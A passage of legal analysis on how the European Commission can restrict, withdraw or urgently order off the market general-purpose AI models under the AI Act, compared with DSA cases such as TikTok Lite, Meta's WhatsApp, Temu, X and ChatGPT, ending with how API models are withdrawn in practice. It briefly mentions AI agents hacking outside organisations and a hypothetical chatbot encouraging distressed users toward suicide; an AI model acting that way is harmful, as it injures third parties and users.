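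A request seems to trigger these rights. The Commission might argue that a request is not yet a "measure, decision or order", but that argument looks weak because Article 93 itself refers to requesting a measure and the recital describes the rights as a safeguard. A structured dialogue could replace the hearing only if the Commission had given its grounds and enough time to answer them.

The Implementing Regulation contains fuller rights, but they apply to fine proceedings, not to the request itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026. The minimum time to answer preliminary findings is 21 days, a week longer than in the March draft described in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The answer may be up to 50 pages long, excluding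 annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

At that stage the provider also receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential passages redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the provider.

Under the Implementing Regulation, the provider's right to see the file begins with the preliminary findings. A provider that wants to see all the evidence for a recall may therefore first have to refuse the recall and wait for the Commission to pursue a fine. It could ask earlier under the right of access in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Regulation's preamble cites, but it would have no detailed rules to support its request and perhaps only 10 working days.

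A provider can also challenge the request in court. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months to ask the General Court to annul an act addressed to it, if the act has binding legal effects. The Commission might argue that a request is only a preparatory step and that the provider should wait and challenge the fine. The court would probably reject this argument, because a company that ignores the request risks a fine, and it should not have to break a rule to find out whether the rule is valid. If the provider lets the two months pass, the court may treat the request as final and refuse to reconsider it in a later case about the fine.

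Challenging the request in court does not suspend it. The provider must ask separately for suspension and show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. The court then weighs the provider's interests against the public's. EU judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival, so the company in the example, with 15% of its revenue at stake, would probably fail on that ground. It might do better by arguing that customers who rebuild their products on a rival's model will not come back.

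Suspension matters because annulment cases often take well over a year. A provider that complies loses revenue during that time, even if it later wins. If it refuses and keeps selling but then loses the case, its fine will probably be larger, because the fine depends partly on how long the failure lasted.

The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it can only uphold the request or annul it, wholly or in part. It cannot replace the request with a milder one.

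### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives providers of these older models until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations. It does not mention the Commission's powers, which began in August 2026 with no exception for older models. The Commission could therefore argue that it may evaluate an older model and request mitigation before the 2027 deadline, since point (b) of Article 93 requires a risk rather than a breach.

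The provider has the better argument. If the duty to comply with a request comes from the general duty to cooperate, it does not apply until 2027, because the duty to cooperate is one of the obligations not due until then. The recital also presents the measures as ways of enforcing obligations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft agrees with the provider and describes the obligations as enforceable for existing models only from August 2027. Until then, the Commission can ask for the recall of an older model but probably cannot fine a provider that refuses.

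A provider's own updates to an older model may also get the delay, but an outsider who modifies that model heavily enough to become a provider has placed a new model on the market and probably gets no extra time. In simpler cases, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the delay applies to both the original and the modified version if both came out before August 2025, and to neither if both came out later.

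According to Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines do not require providers to retrain older models or make them "unlearn" (remove the effect of particular training data) where this is impossible, even after August 2027. The same applies where information about the training data is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. This should limit what the Commission demands in a compliance request, but it would not by itself protect a dangerous model from a recall.

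The delay matters less for models on a provider's own servers, since companies often retire these within a couple of years. Models with open weights can stay in use much longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone who kept a copy can still run it.

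## Urgent orders before a finding of breach

A provider can contest an Article 93 request for months while its model stays on the market. The European Commission has given itself a faster option for emergencies. Under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it may "by decision, order interim measures" against the provider of a general-purpose model before it opens proceedings for a fine. Interim measures are temporary orders that a regulator issues while still investigating whether a company broke the law. The regulation's only example is preventing a model from being made available on the market.

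The Commission can issue an urgent order only if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, even if the provider might later disprove it. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, "safety requirements" or another public interest that the Act covers. The drafters presumably meant safety itself, since a requirement cannot be damaged.

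Suppose agents running on a new model with systemic risk start breaking into hospitals' computers, and the provider has neither reported the incidents nor tested for this danger. The missing report and tests would be prima facie evidence of a breach of Article 55, and the continuing break-ins would make the case urgent. That same week, without a formal evaluation, the Commission could order the provider to stop supplying the model.

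Because the Commission must find a breach, the power does not cover some dangerous models. For example, the provider of a model released before August 2025 would probably not be in breach until its duties fall due in August 2027.

### How the power compares with Article 70 of the DSA

The Commission seems to have adapted the clause from Article 70 of the DSA, which lets it issue urgent orders against the largest online platforms and search engines. Much of the wording matches, but Article 5(3) leaves out how long an order lasts and what happens if the company ignores it.

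| | DSA, Article 70 | Implementing Regulation, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, by decision | The Commission, by decision |
| Stage | During proceedings that may lead to a finding of breach | Before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine |
| Standard of proof | Prima facie finding of an infringement | Prima facie finding of an infringement |
| Type of harm | Risk of serious damage to users of the service | Risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act |
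| Duration | A period that the order must specify | No rule |
| Renewal | Possible where necessary and appropriate | No rule |
| Penalty for breach | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay | No specific penalty |

The wider definition of harm matters for agents. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the victims were not necessarily customers of either company. Article 5(3) would cover those victims, whereas a test limited to users might not have covered them.

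The rule on timing is harder to explain. Under the DSA, the Commission can issue urgent orders only after opening proceedings, whereas under Article 5(3) it seems to lose that power once it opens them. The drafters may only have wanted to make clear that the Commission need not wait, but they wrote "before opening proceedings" and did not mention the period afterwards. If investigators discovered a new danger six months into a case, the Commission would probably have to send an Article 93 request instead.

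The Commission also doesn't have to open proceedings after issuing an order. A provider could in theory stay off the market indefinitely without receiving preliminary findings or seeing the Commission's file. A court would probably not allow this for long, because an interim measure has to be temporary. The Commission could avoid that objection by setting an end date in the order and stating what the provider must do to have it lifted.

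The largest practical difference is the missing penalty. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list breaching an interim order as conduct that can lead to a fine, and it has no daily payments that the Commission can clearly use. If the company with €20 billion in turnover from the earlier example were a platform that defied an order under Article 70, it could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion and owe about €2.7 million for each day it did not comply. That daily payment is close to the €3.3 million a day that withdrawing its model would cost it.

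The Commission would need another ground for a fine. It could fine the provider for the infringement that justified the order, and treat the defiance as making that infringement more serious. It could argue that the provider had breached its general duty to cooperate. Or it could follow the order with an Article 93 request for the same measure, since Article 101 lists refusal of such a request as a ground for a fine. An order might still have some effect without a fine, because cloud companies and large customers may not want to keep using a model that the Commission has ordered off the market.

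### Whether the Commission can give itself this power

None of the AI Act's articles on enforcement against model providers mentions interim measures. The Commission created the power to order them in an implementing regulation. Under the EU treaties, such a regulation may only settle how a law is carried out. In a 2014 case about EURES, the EU's employment services network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it.

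The Commission bases the implementing regulation on two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) requires it to set out arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to take a model off the market is not part of an evaluation. It is also hard to describe as a safeguard, and Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation provides for it before proceedings begin. The regulation's preamble explains the rules on experts, hearings, access to the file and time limits, but does not mention interim measures.

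The Commission's best argument comes from competition law. In Camera Care (1980), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's power to take final decisions could become useless if a company did the damage before the decision came. It required the orders to be urgent, temporary and open to review by a court.

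The Commission could say the same about Article 93, since asking a provider to withdraw a model achieves little after the disaster has happened. It could add that a temporary stop is milder than the lasting withdrawal it can already request. The AI Committee, in which the member states vote on the Commission's implementing acts, also backed the regulation, but that support cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not contain.

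But the analogy with Camera Care has a weakness. In competition cases, the Commission could order a company to end a breach in its final decision, so an interim order only let it act sooner. Under the AI Act, proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine or in closure of the case, and Article 93 lets the Commission request a withdrawal but not impose one. An interim ban would therefore give the Commission more power before it proves a breach than after.

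Lawmakers have also granted this power explicitly in other laws, including the 2003 competition rules and the 2022 DSA. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to a similar clause in Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. The AI Act itself requires national authorities to take provisional measures against dangerous AI systems whose operators fail to correct them. Lawmakers therefore had several clauses they could have copied if they had wanted to give the Commission an equivalent power over models.

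The case against Article 5(3) looks stronger. A court could well refuse to apply it, at least as a power to impose a binding ban. The court might uphold part of the clause by reading it as permission to send an urgent Article 93 request before opening fine proceedings, but the word "order" does not fit that reading well.

The clause already appeared as Article 5(3) in the draft of 12 March 2026, which was open for public comment until 9 April, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the same conditions, including the prima facie finding. PPC Land warned that an order could disrupt advertising campaigns built on the affected model, but neither outlet questioned the Commission's authority to issue one.

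In the consultation, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that providers would have no way to contest the terms of access to their models before having to comply, citing the right to an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The objection, as PPC Land reports it, concerned evaluations. It applies more strongly to an order that takes a model off the market.

The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a provider that receives an order can still argue in court that Article 5(3) is invalid. It can also ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. In 2001 the Commission issued an interim order against IMS Health, a company that sold data on pharmaceutical sales. According to Steptoe, the court suspended the order within months because the Commission's legal assessment was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable.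 The Commission later withdrew it. A provider facing an order under Article 5(3) could raise doubts about both the alleged breach and whether the power to issue the order exists.

The Commission therefore has good reason to make an urgent Article 93 request instead. Nobody disputes its power to do so, and it can set a short deadline, postpone the hearing and fine the provider for refusing. The only disadvantage is that a request is not binding, as an order would be.

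The DSA also allows the Commission to issue urgent orders against some AI products. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If ChatGPT posed an urgent risk to its users, the Commission could issue an order under Article 70 of the DSA and enforce it with fines and daily penalty payments. But it would need a prima facie breach of the DSA, not the AI Act, and the order would cover ChatGPT as a service, not the model behind it.

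### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Adult users could earn points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 17 April, the Commission asked TikTok to hand over its assessment by the next day, but TikTok did not.

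On 22 April the European Commission (2024) opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend TikTok's rewards programme throughout the EU until it had assessed the programme's safety. It said that it could renew the suspension. The Commission suspected a prima facie breach because of TikTok's missing assessment, and saw a risk of serious damage to users' mental health. It was particularly worried about children because it doubted that TikTok checked users' ages effectively. TikTok had until 24 April to respond.

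TikTok suspended the programme on the day of the deadline, and the Commission never adopted the interim order. In its statement of 24 April, the European Commission (2024) described an initial 60-day suspension, starting that day for new users and by 1 May at the latest for everyone else. TikTok also paused the launch of the app in other EU countries.

The case ended on 5 August, 105 days after it began. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding, so breaking them would itself breach the DSA. This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA. ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns* reported that TikTok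 did not concede that it had broken the law.

A threat can evidently work within two days, but the conditions here were unusually favourable. The threat covered a single feature that was only weeks old and available in two countries, so TikTok gave up little by suspending it. The breach was also easy to allege, because the Commission had to prove only that TikTok had failed to produce an assessment it should have completed before launch, not that the rewards were addictive.

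The Commission could sometimes proceed in the same way under the AI Act. A provider that released a model with systemic risk and could not show any assessment would be in much the same position as TikTok. The Commission would find it harder to show an apparent breach if the provider had submitted hundreds of pages of test results, even if the tests were poor.

A threat under Article 5(3) would probably also put less pressure on a company. TikTok faced an explicit power and a fine of up to 6% of turnover for defying it, whereas a model provider's lawyers could advise that the power may be invalid and that no fine applies directly to defying it. The provider might still give in, particularly if its model had just caused visible harm, but it would have more reason than TikTok to resist.

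### Meta and AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission adopted an interim order against Meta in 2026 under competition law. Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through an API. Companies could previously use this API to offer AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Poke inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose assistants from the API, and from 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained in WhatsApp.

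The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February, warning that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban and sent further objections in April. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that Meta had an oral hearing on 5 May. The Commission issued the order on 9 June, giving Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms.

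The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) bases the order on a risk of "serious and irreparable" harm to competition in the growing market for AI assistants. Smaller companies could still challenge large ones in that market, and the Commission feared that cutting them off from WhatsApp's users would entrench Meta's position before a final decision. This legal test is stricter than those in Article 5(3) and the DSA, which require a risk of serious damage but do not say it must be irreparable.

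Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that its fees restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, MLex's summary of the full decision published in October. Meta also called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

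This was much slower than the TikTok case. The Commission took about six months from opening the investigation to issuing the order, and rivals had been banned or charged fees for almost five of those months. Competition law required it to analyse WhatsApp's market position and give Meta two rounds of objections and a hearing. An order against a model provider could come faster because Article 5(3) sets out no such steps, but a rushed order would be easier to challenge in court.

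The threat only partly worked. Meta changed its policy within weeks of the first objections, but the new policy preserved its own assistant's advantage. A model provider could respond to a threatened ban in a similar way. It might add a filter or limit a dangerous feature to paying customers, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that was enough while the model stayed on the market. TikTok's suspension was easier to judge because the rewards were either available or not.

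The order seems to have worked quickly for at least one rival. Two days later, Poke told MLex that its assistant would again be available on WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). Meta risked a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover for defying the order, and daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May (2026), states that the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

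The order was only the Commission's second under the competition rules in force since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, defended it partly by saying that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The Commission could make a similar argument about a model released last week. But if thousands of companies had spent a year building products on a model, an interim order would disrupt them as well as the provider, and they could not recover the lost time if the provider later won in court.

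The WhatsApp order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Three years is a reasonable limit for access to a messaging service that will probably still exist then. But companies often replace an AI model within a couple of years, so an interim order of the same length could keep a model off the market for the rest of its commercial life before the Commission had proved any breach.

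## Enhanced supervision and suspension under the DSA

Interim measures apply before the Commission has proved a breach. Under the DSA, the Commission then supervises the company while it repairs the breach, and if nothing else works, a national court can temporarily cut off access to the service. The AI Act provides for neither this supervision nor a court-ordered suspension for general-purpose AI models.

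Article 75 of the DSA governs the first stage, enhanced supervision. The Commission must use it when a very large platform or search engine breaks a duty that applies only to services of that size. The main duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the DSA are risks from a service and how people use it, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children. These risks do not depend on how capable a model is. Other duties include keeping a public archive of advertisements and giving researchers access to data.

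### From a breach to an action plan

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 14 days to reply.
2. It adopts a non-compliance decision under Article 73, which orders the company to comply within a reasonable period. It may add a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
3. The company submits an action plan. The plan must include an independent audit of the other measures and name the auditors, their method and their timetable.
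4. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, gives its opinion on the plan within a month.
5. Within another month, the Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient and sets a period for carrying it out.
6. The Commission monitors progress through the audit report and the company's updates, and can demand more information.

If the company submits no plan or a weak one, or carries out a good one badly, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments under Article 76. The article caps them at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which is ambiguous. Peers reads this as 5% of annual turnover per day. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could then owe €1 billion a day, or a full year's turnover in 20 days. The more likely meaning is 5% of average daily turnover, because the DSA's parallel rule for national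 regulators uses that wording.

### Temu

The Commission opened proceedings against Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, on 31 October 2024. It sent preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping, not on evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. In a mystery-shopping exercise for the Commission, a very high share of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

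Temu had until 28 August to submit its action plan, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan's five measures. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use reliable metrics to check whether its safeguards work, and look for gaps in its content moderation. It will also examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods and how sellers misuse its features to promote them.

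News outlets disagree about what Temu must do in the four months the Commission gave it. According to The Brussels Times, Temu must produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026), it must put the whole plan in place. The difference may not matter much, since the plan consists largely of a better risk assessment. The four months end in late February 2027, almost 28 months after the Commission opened the case.

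Temu has kept operating throughout. The reported measures mostly concern finding and measuring illegal goods, because the breach was a poor risk assessment. Temu also has a separate duty to reduce the risks, and on 17 November, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was breaching that duty too. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. If the Commission confirms the finding, Temu will have to write a second action plan.

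Further decisions may follow. Tech Policy Press' *EU Tests Limits of Platform Risk Assessments With 200 Million Temu Fine* noted that the May decision closed only one of the investigation's four strands and left open those on addictive design, the transparency of recommendations and researchers' access to data.

This pace can work for a marketplace that will still exist in five years. It would also suit an AI provider with thin documentation or a poor risk assessment. But it would achieve little against a dangerous model that its provider plans to replace within a year.

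### X

The Commission can accept a plan that the national regulators consider inadequate, as it did with the social network X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. European Interest, a news site, reported that X had 90 working days to submit an action plan on its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data.

The decision also covered X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. X only had to tell the Commission within 60 working days what it would do about them. The ban on deceptive design applies to smaller platforms too, so it falls outside enhanced supervision.

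X promised better search tools for its advertising archive, faster screening of researchers' applications and free access to data. On 15 June 2026 the Board found these changes partially adequate but judged the plan as a whole insufficient because of weaknesses in the audit. This objection was serious because the audit is the main independent check on whether a company has kept its promises.

The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion but does not have to follow it. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, as MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the Commission "clarified several points" for X to consider and will pay particular attention to the Board's concerns. X has until about mid-January 2027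 to carry out the plan, and the audit will follow.

### When a court can cut off access

The Commission cannot suspend a platform itself. Under Article 82 of the DSA, it can ask a national regulator to start the process, but only if:

- it has exhausted its other enforcement powers under the DSA;
- the breach continues;
- the breach causes serious harm that no other power under EU or national law could avoid.

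The Commission must first give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. It then sends the request to the Digital Services Coordinator, the lead DSA regulator in the country where the company has its EU base.

Under Article 51(3), the coordinator first requires the company's management to examine the problem, adopt another action plan and report on the results. If the company does not do enough and the serious harm continues, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access, but only if the breach also entails a criminal offence involving a threat to people's life or safety. Peers describes the overall threshold as very high.

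The defects in X's advertising archive would not meet this threshold, however long the company refused to fix them. Temu is a harder case. A faulty charger can kill someone, and knowingly selling one may be a crime, but the offender might be the seller rather than Temu. Article 51(3) does not specify who must have committed the offence.

The company, the addressees of the order and anyone else with a legitimate interest can take part in the court case. The addressees would presumably include internet access providers if they had to block the service. The Commission can send the court written observations but needs the court's permission to speak.

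A restriction lasts four weeks. The court can let the coordinator extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a number of extensions that the court sets. Before each extension, the coordinator must check that the company has still not taken the necessary measures and that the restriction does not unduly limit access to lawful information, considering how many people it affects and whether they have good alternatives. Once the extensions run out, the coordinator has to go back to court.

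It is unclear whether a coordinator could refuse the Commission's request. Article 50 forbids coordinators to take instructions from any other public authority, which suggests that they could refuse. But under the same article, this independence does not affect their tasks within the DSA's enforcement system, and acting on such a request may be one of those tasks.

There is no public record of the Commission ever making such a request. It adopted its first non-compliance decision, against X, only a year ago. X still has time to carry out its plan, so the Commission could hardly say that it had exhausted its other powers in that case.

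### How the DSA compares with Article 93

| | AI Act, Article 93 | DSA, Articles 82 and 51(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Temporary restriction of access to a service |
| Who decides | The Commission | A national court, on a coordinator's application |
| What must come first | No fixed steps, but the measure must be necessary and appropriate | Every other enforcement power the Commission has under the DSA, then a plan from the company's management |
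| Harm required | Not specified | Serious harm and a criminal offence that threatens life or safety |
| Duration | No limit | Four weeks, renewable |
| Role of outsiders | None required | They can comment beforehand and take part in the court case |
| If the company resists | The Commission can fine it | The court's order can bind others, such as internet access providers |

Lawmakers probably put suspension last in the DSA because blocking a social network to stop some illegal posts also blocks millions of lawful ones. They treated AI models more like products, and a product-safety authority can usually order a dangerous product withdrawn from sale without a judge's approval.

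The analogy with products gets weaker as more people use chatbots to find information and write what they publish. Article 93 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to consider access to lawful information or the alternatives open to users. A provider could still raise both points in court, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information, but normally only after receiving the Commission's request.

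The DSA's final measure is stronger than a request under Article 93 of the AI Act. If a court orders internet access providers to block a service, most users lose access even if the company refuses to cooperate. An Article 93 request can come much earlier, but it works only if the model provider acts on it.

Article 93 also lacks anything like enhanced supervision. Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office monitor providers in general, but no rule requires a provider that receives a request to submit a plan, hire an auditor or report on its progress. Such duties would be of little use when the Commission asks a provider to switch off a model on its own servers, since anyone can check whether the API still responds, but they would help the Commission find out whether the safeguards a provider has promised work.

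The Commission could fill much of this gap by writing the steps into its request. For example, it could ask the provider to submit a plan within two weeks, pay for tests by an independent laboratory and send the results to the AI Office. It could also accept binding commitments on similar terms from the provider of a model with systemic risk. X's case suggests that the Commission should settle the audit's details before it accepts a plan, while the company still has a reason to make concessions.

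The DSA also makes enforcement more public. Article 80 requires the Commission to publish its decisions on breaches, commitments, interim measures and penalties, including their main content. Researchers could therefore compare X's promises with what it later did. If the Commission asked a provider to restrict a model under the AI Act and neither announced it, the software company behind the hospital tool might learn of the request only when its access changed.

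### Three ways to act against ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the designation threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, describe ChatGPT as the first standalone AI service that the Commission directly supervises under the DSA.

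The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query, and that returns results in any format. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission classifies ChatGPT as a search engine partly because it can answer questions. OpenAI could argue that the definition does not fit when ChatGPT writes code or chats with a lonely user without searching the web. It could also challenge the designation in court, though Peers notes that Amazon and Zalando lost similar challenges in the General Court and have appealed. Both companies run online shops, so their cases give little guidance on chatbots.

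The heavier duties will not apply to ChatGPT until the end of December 2026, according to PPC Land, or January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Until then, the Commission cannot find OpenAI in breach of the duties that lead to enhanced supervision.

Suppose that in spring 2027 OpenAI moves ChatGPT to a new model, and the chatbot starts encouraging some distressed users to end their lives. The Commission could act against the model under Article 93 of the AI Act, against ChatGPT as an AI system under other parts of that Act, or against ChatGPT as an online service under the DSA.

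If the Commission asked for a withdrawal under Article 93, OpenAI could comply by returning ChatGPT to the previous model, as it did when it rolled back GPT-4o in 2025. But the hospital tool, which does not interact with patients, would also lose the new model.

Action against ChatGPT would not affect the hospital. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus in 2026, the Commission can take such action because OpenAI provides both ChatGPT and the model. (Article 75 of the DSA, on enhanced supervision, is a separate provision.) Article 79 of the AI Act sets out the procedure. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If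 the company fails to act, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

That is faster than the DSA and, unlike Article 93, leads to a binding prohibition. But a breach would be hard to prove, because the AI Act puts few duties on an ordinary chatbot. The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet and might not cover ChatGPT when they do. The Commission would probably have to rely on Article 5, which bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as their age or a disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It would need to show that ChatGPT had distorted users' behaviour in one of these ways, which is harder than showing it gave terrible advice.

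Article 79 is also awkward for the Commission to use. Lawmakers wrote it for national authorities that protect their own markets, and it gives other member states and the Commission three months to object to a national ban. That step makes little sense if the Commission imposed the ban itself.

Under the DSA, the Commission would ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and reduced the risks to its users. The DSA lists serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being as a systemic risk. The duty to assess and reduce such risks applies to the service, whichever model runs it. If weak age checks or the chatbot's memory of past conversations had contributed to the harm, OpenAI could not end the case just by changing models.

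The Commission could issue an interim order much sooner, but if the case moved as slowly as Temu's, it would reach a decision in late 2028 and accept an action plan in spring 2029. A suspension would come after that. Because OpenAI serves EU users through a company in Dublin, the Commission would send its request for a suspension to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which would have to apply to an Irish court. Irish law makes it a crime to aid or counsel a suicide, but it is far from clear that a company can commit that crime through a chatbot.

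The choice between the DSA and Article 93 of the AI Act should depend on where the danger comes from. The Commission could test this by querying the model through the API, without ChatGPT's instructions and memory. If the model gives the same dangerous answers, other companies' products may be dangerous too, and Article 93 is the better tool. If the problem disappears, withdrawing the model would take it away from many customers because of a fault in one product.

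The Commission could also pursue more than one case. The EU Charter limits the Commission's power to punish a company twice for the same conduct, but in bpost (2022) the Court of Justice allowed parallel proceedings under two laws with different aims, if the authorities coordinate and the combined penalties are proportionate. Peers notes that the courts have not yet considered how the DSA overlaps with other EU laws.

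The designation may also have given OpenAI a new defence against Article 93. Recital 118 of the AI Act places models embedded in very large platforms and search engines under the DSA's risk-management rules. It presumes that their providers meet the corresponding AI Act obligations, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could argue that the DSA already covers harm to distressed users, so the Commission should act under the DSA.

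This argument would be much weaker if the model helped people make weapons or its agents broke into other companies' computers, because the DSA covers such dangers only in general terms, if at all. It also does not apply to the hospital tool, which uses the model outside any search engine. But for harm to ChatGPT's own users, the designation could make the Commission more likely to use the DSA, which is the slower law.

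## Withdrawing a model served over an API

If OpenAI agreed to withdraw a model, its engineers would have to close every route by which customers reach it. Four things happen when the hospital tool asks a hosted model for a discharge letter:

1. The tool contacts an endpoint, a web address where the provider accepts requests. It sends the doctor's notes, the name of the model it wants and a key that identifies the software company.
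2. The provider's software checks the key and looks up the name.
3. The request goes to servers that hold the model's weights in memory.
4. Those servers write the letter and send it back.

The provider can stop the model at step 2 by rejecting requests that name it. The key still works for other models, and the weights stay where they are. The programmer Simon Willison recorded Anthropic doing this on 12 June 2026 in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). His script sent Claude Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time. At 9:59 the script received a "not found" error, with a recommendation to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

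### Names, resellers and regions

A model can have several names, and blocking one does not block the others. Providers often offer an alias that always leads to the newest version, and they may sell one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still led to either product.

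Users can also reach a model through other companies' services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold Fable 5 through a separate Claude platform and through Bedrock, its service for renting models. Bedrock offered the model on two kinds of endpoint, with servers in Virginia and Stockholm. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), a Microsoft-owned platform for programmers, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day. An Article 93 request would not have bound either company if it had refused.

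A model can also be available through some of these routes and not others. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried three ways of reaching it on Bedrock. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that only one worked, although AWS listed the model as active in five regions. A regulator therefore can't confirm a withdrawal with one failed request. The Commission could ask the provider for a list of every model name, endpoint and reseller, and then test them all from an ordinary EU customer account.

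To block a country, a provider can use customers' billing addresses or their IP addresses, which show roughly where an internet connection comes from. Removing a model from servers in Stockholm would not withdraw it from the EU, because a customer in Paris could still use it on servers in Virginia. IP addresses can also mislead. If a software company runs a hospital tool from servers in Virginia, its requests reach OpenAI from Virginia even when the doctor using the tool is in Lyon. The Commission would need to specify whether a withdrawal covers customers based in the EU, products sold there, or both.

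### Sending requests to an older model

Products built on a withdrawn model either stop working or switch to another model. Anthropic's API returned an error, which left that choice to Anthropic's customers. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched its users' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for almost 19 days, according to its status log, preserved in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

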